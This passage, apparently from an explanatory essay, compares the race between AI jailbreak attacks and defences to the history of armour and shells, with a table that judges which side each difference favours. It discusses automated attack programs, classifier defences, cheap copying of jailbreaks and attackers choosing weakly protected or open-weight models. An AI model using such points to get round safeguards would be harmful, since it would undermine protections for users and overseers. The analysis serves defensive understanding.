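Better metallurgy improved both shells and plates, but engineers still had to design them. AI systems can now do much of the work of attacking and defending other AI systems.

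AISI's attack program made hundreds of thousands of attempts without a person writing each one, and language models write the examples that train Anthropic's defensive classifiers. A developer can also test its safeguards with a new model before anyone outside the company can use it. Outsiders may have to rely on an older or open-weight model for the same work, since the best-protected models are likely to refuse.

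These advantages help a defender only if it uses them. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex. If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, the result will depend on which side gains more from extra work, and it is too early to tell which side that will be.

### Which side each difference favours

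The directions in this table can't be added up, because some differences cancel others. Quick repair, for example, doesn't help once an attacker has downloaded the model.

| Difference from armour | Direction | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No formula predicts which attacks will work | Undecided | Whether developers' tests find weaknesses before attackers do |
| No outside filter can guarantee to catch everything | Towards attack, slightly | How well classifiers can use the model's internal calculations |
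| Copying a jailbreak costs almost nothing | Towards attack | How soon wide use gives a jailbreak away |
| A company can repair its model for everyone in days or weeks | Towards defence | Whether the company learns of the jailbreak and runs the model itself |
| Attackers can practise on the real model, but the company can watch them | Undecided | The quality of monitoring and the price of a new account |
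| Attackers can choose the weakest capable model | Towards attack | How far open-weight and poorly protected models lag behind |
| More capable models make each success more harmful | Towards attack | Whether success rates fall faster than the possible harm grows |
| AI does work for both sides | Undecided | Which side gains more from cheap, automated work |
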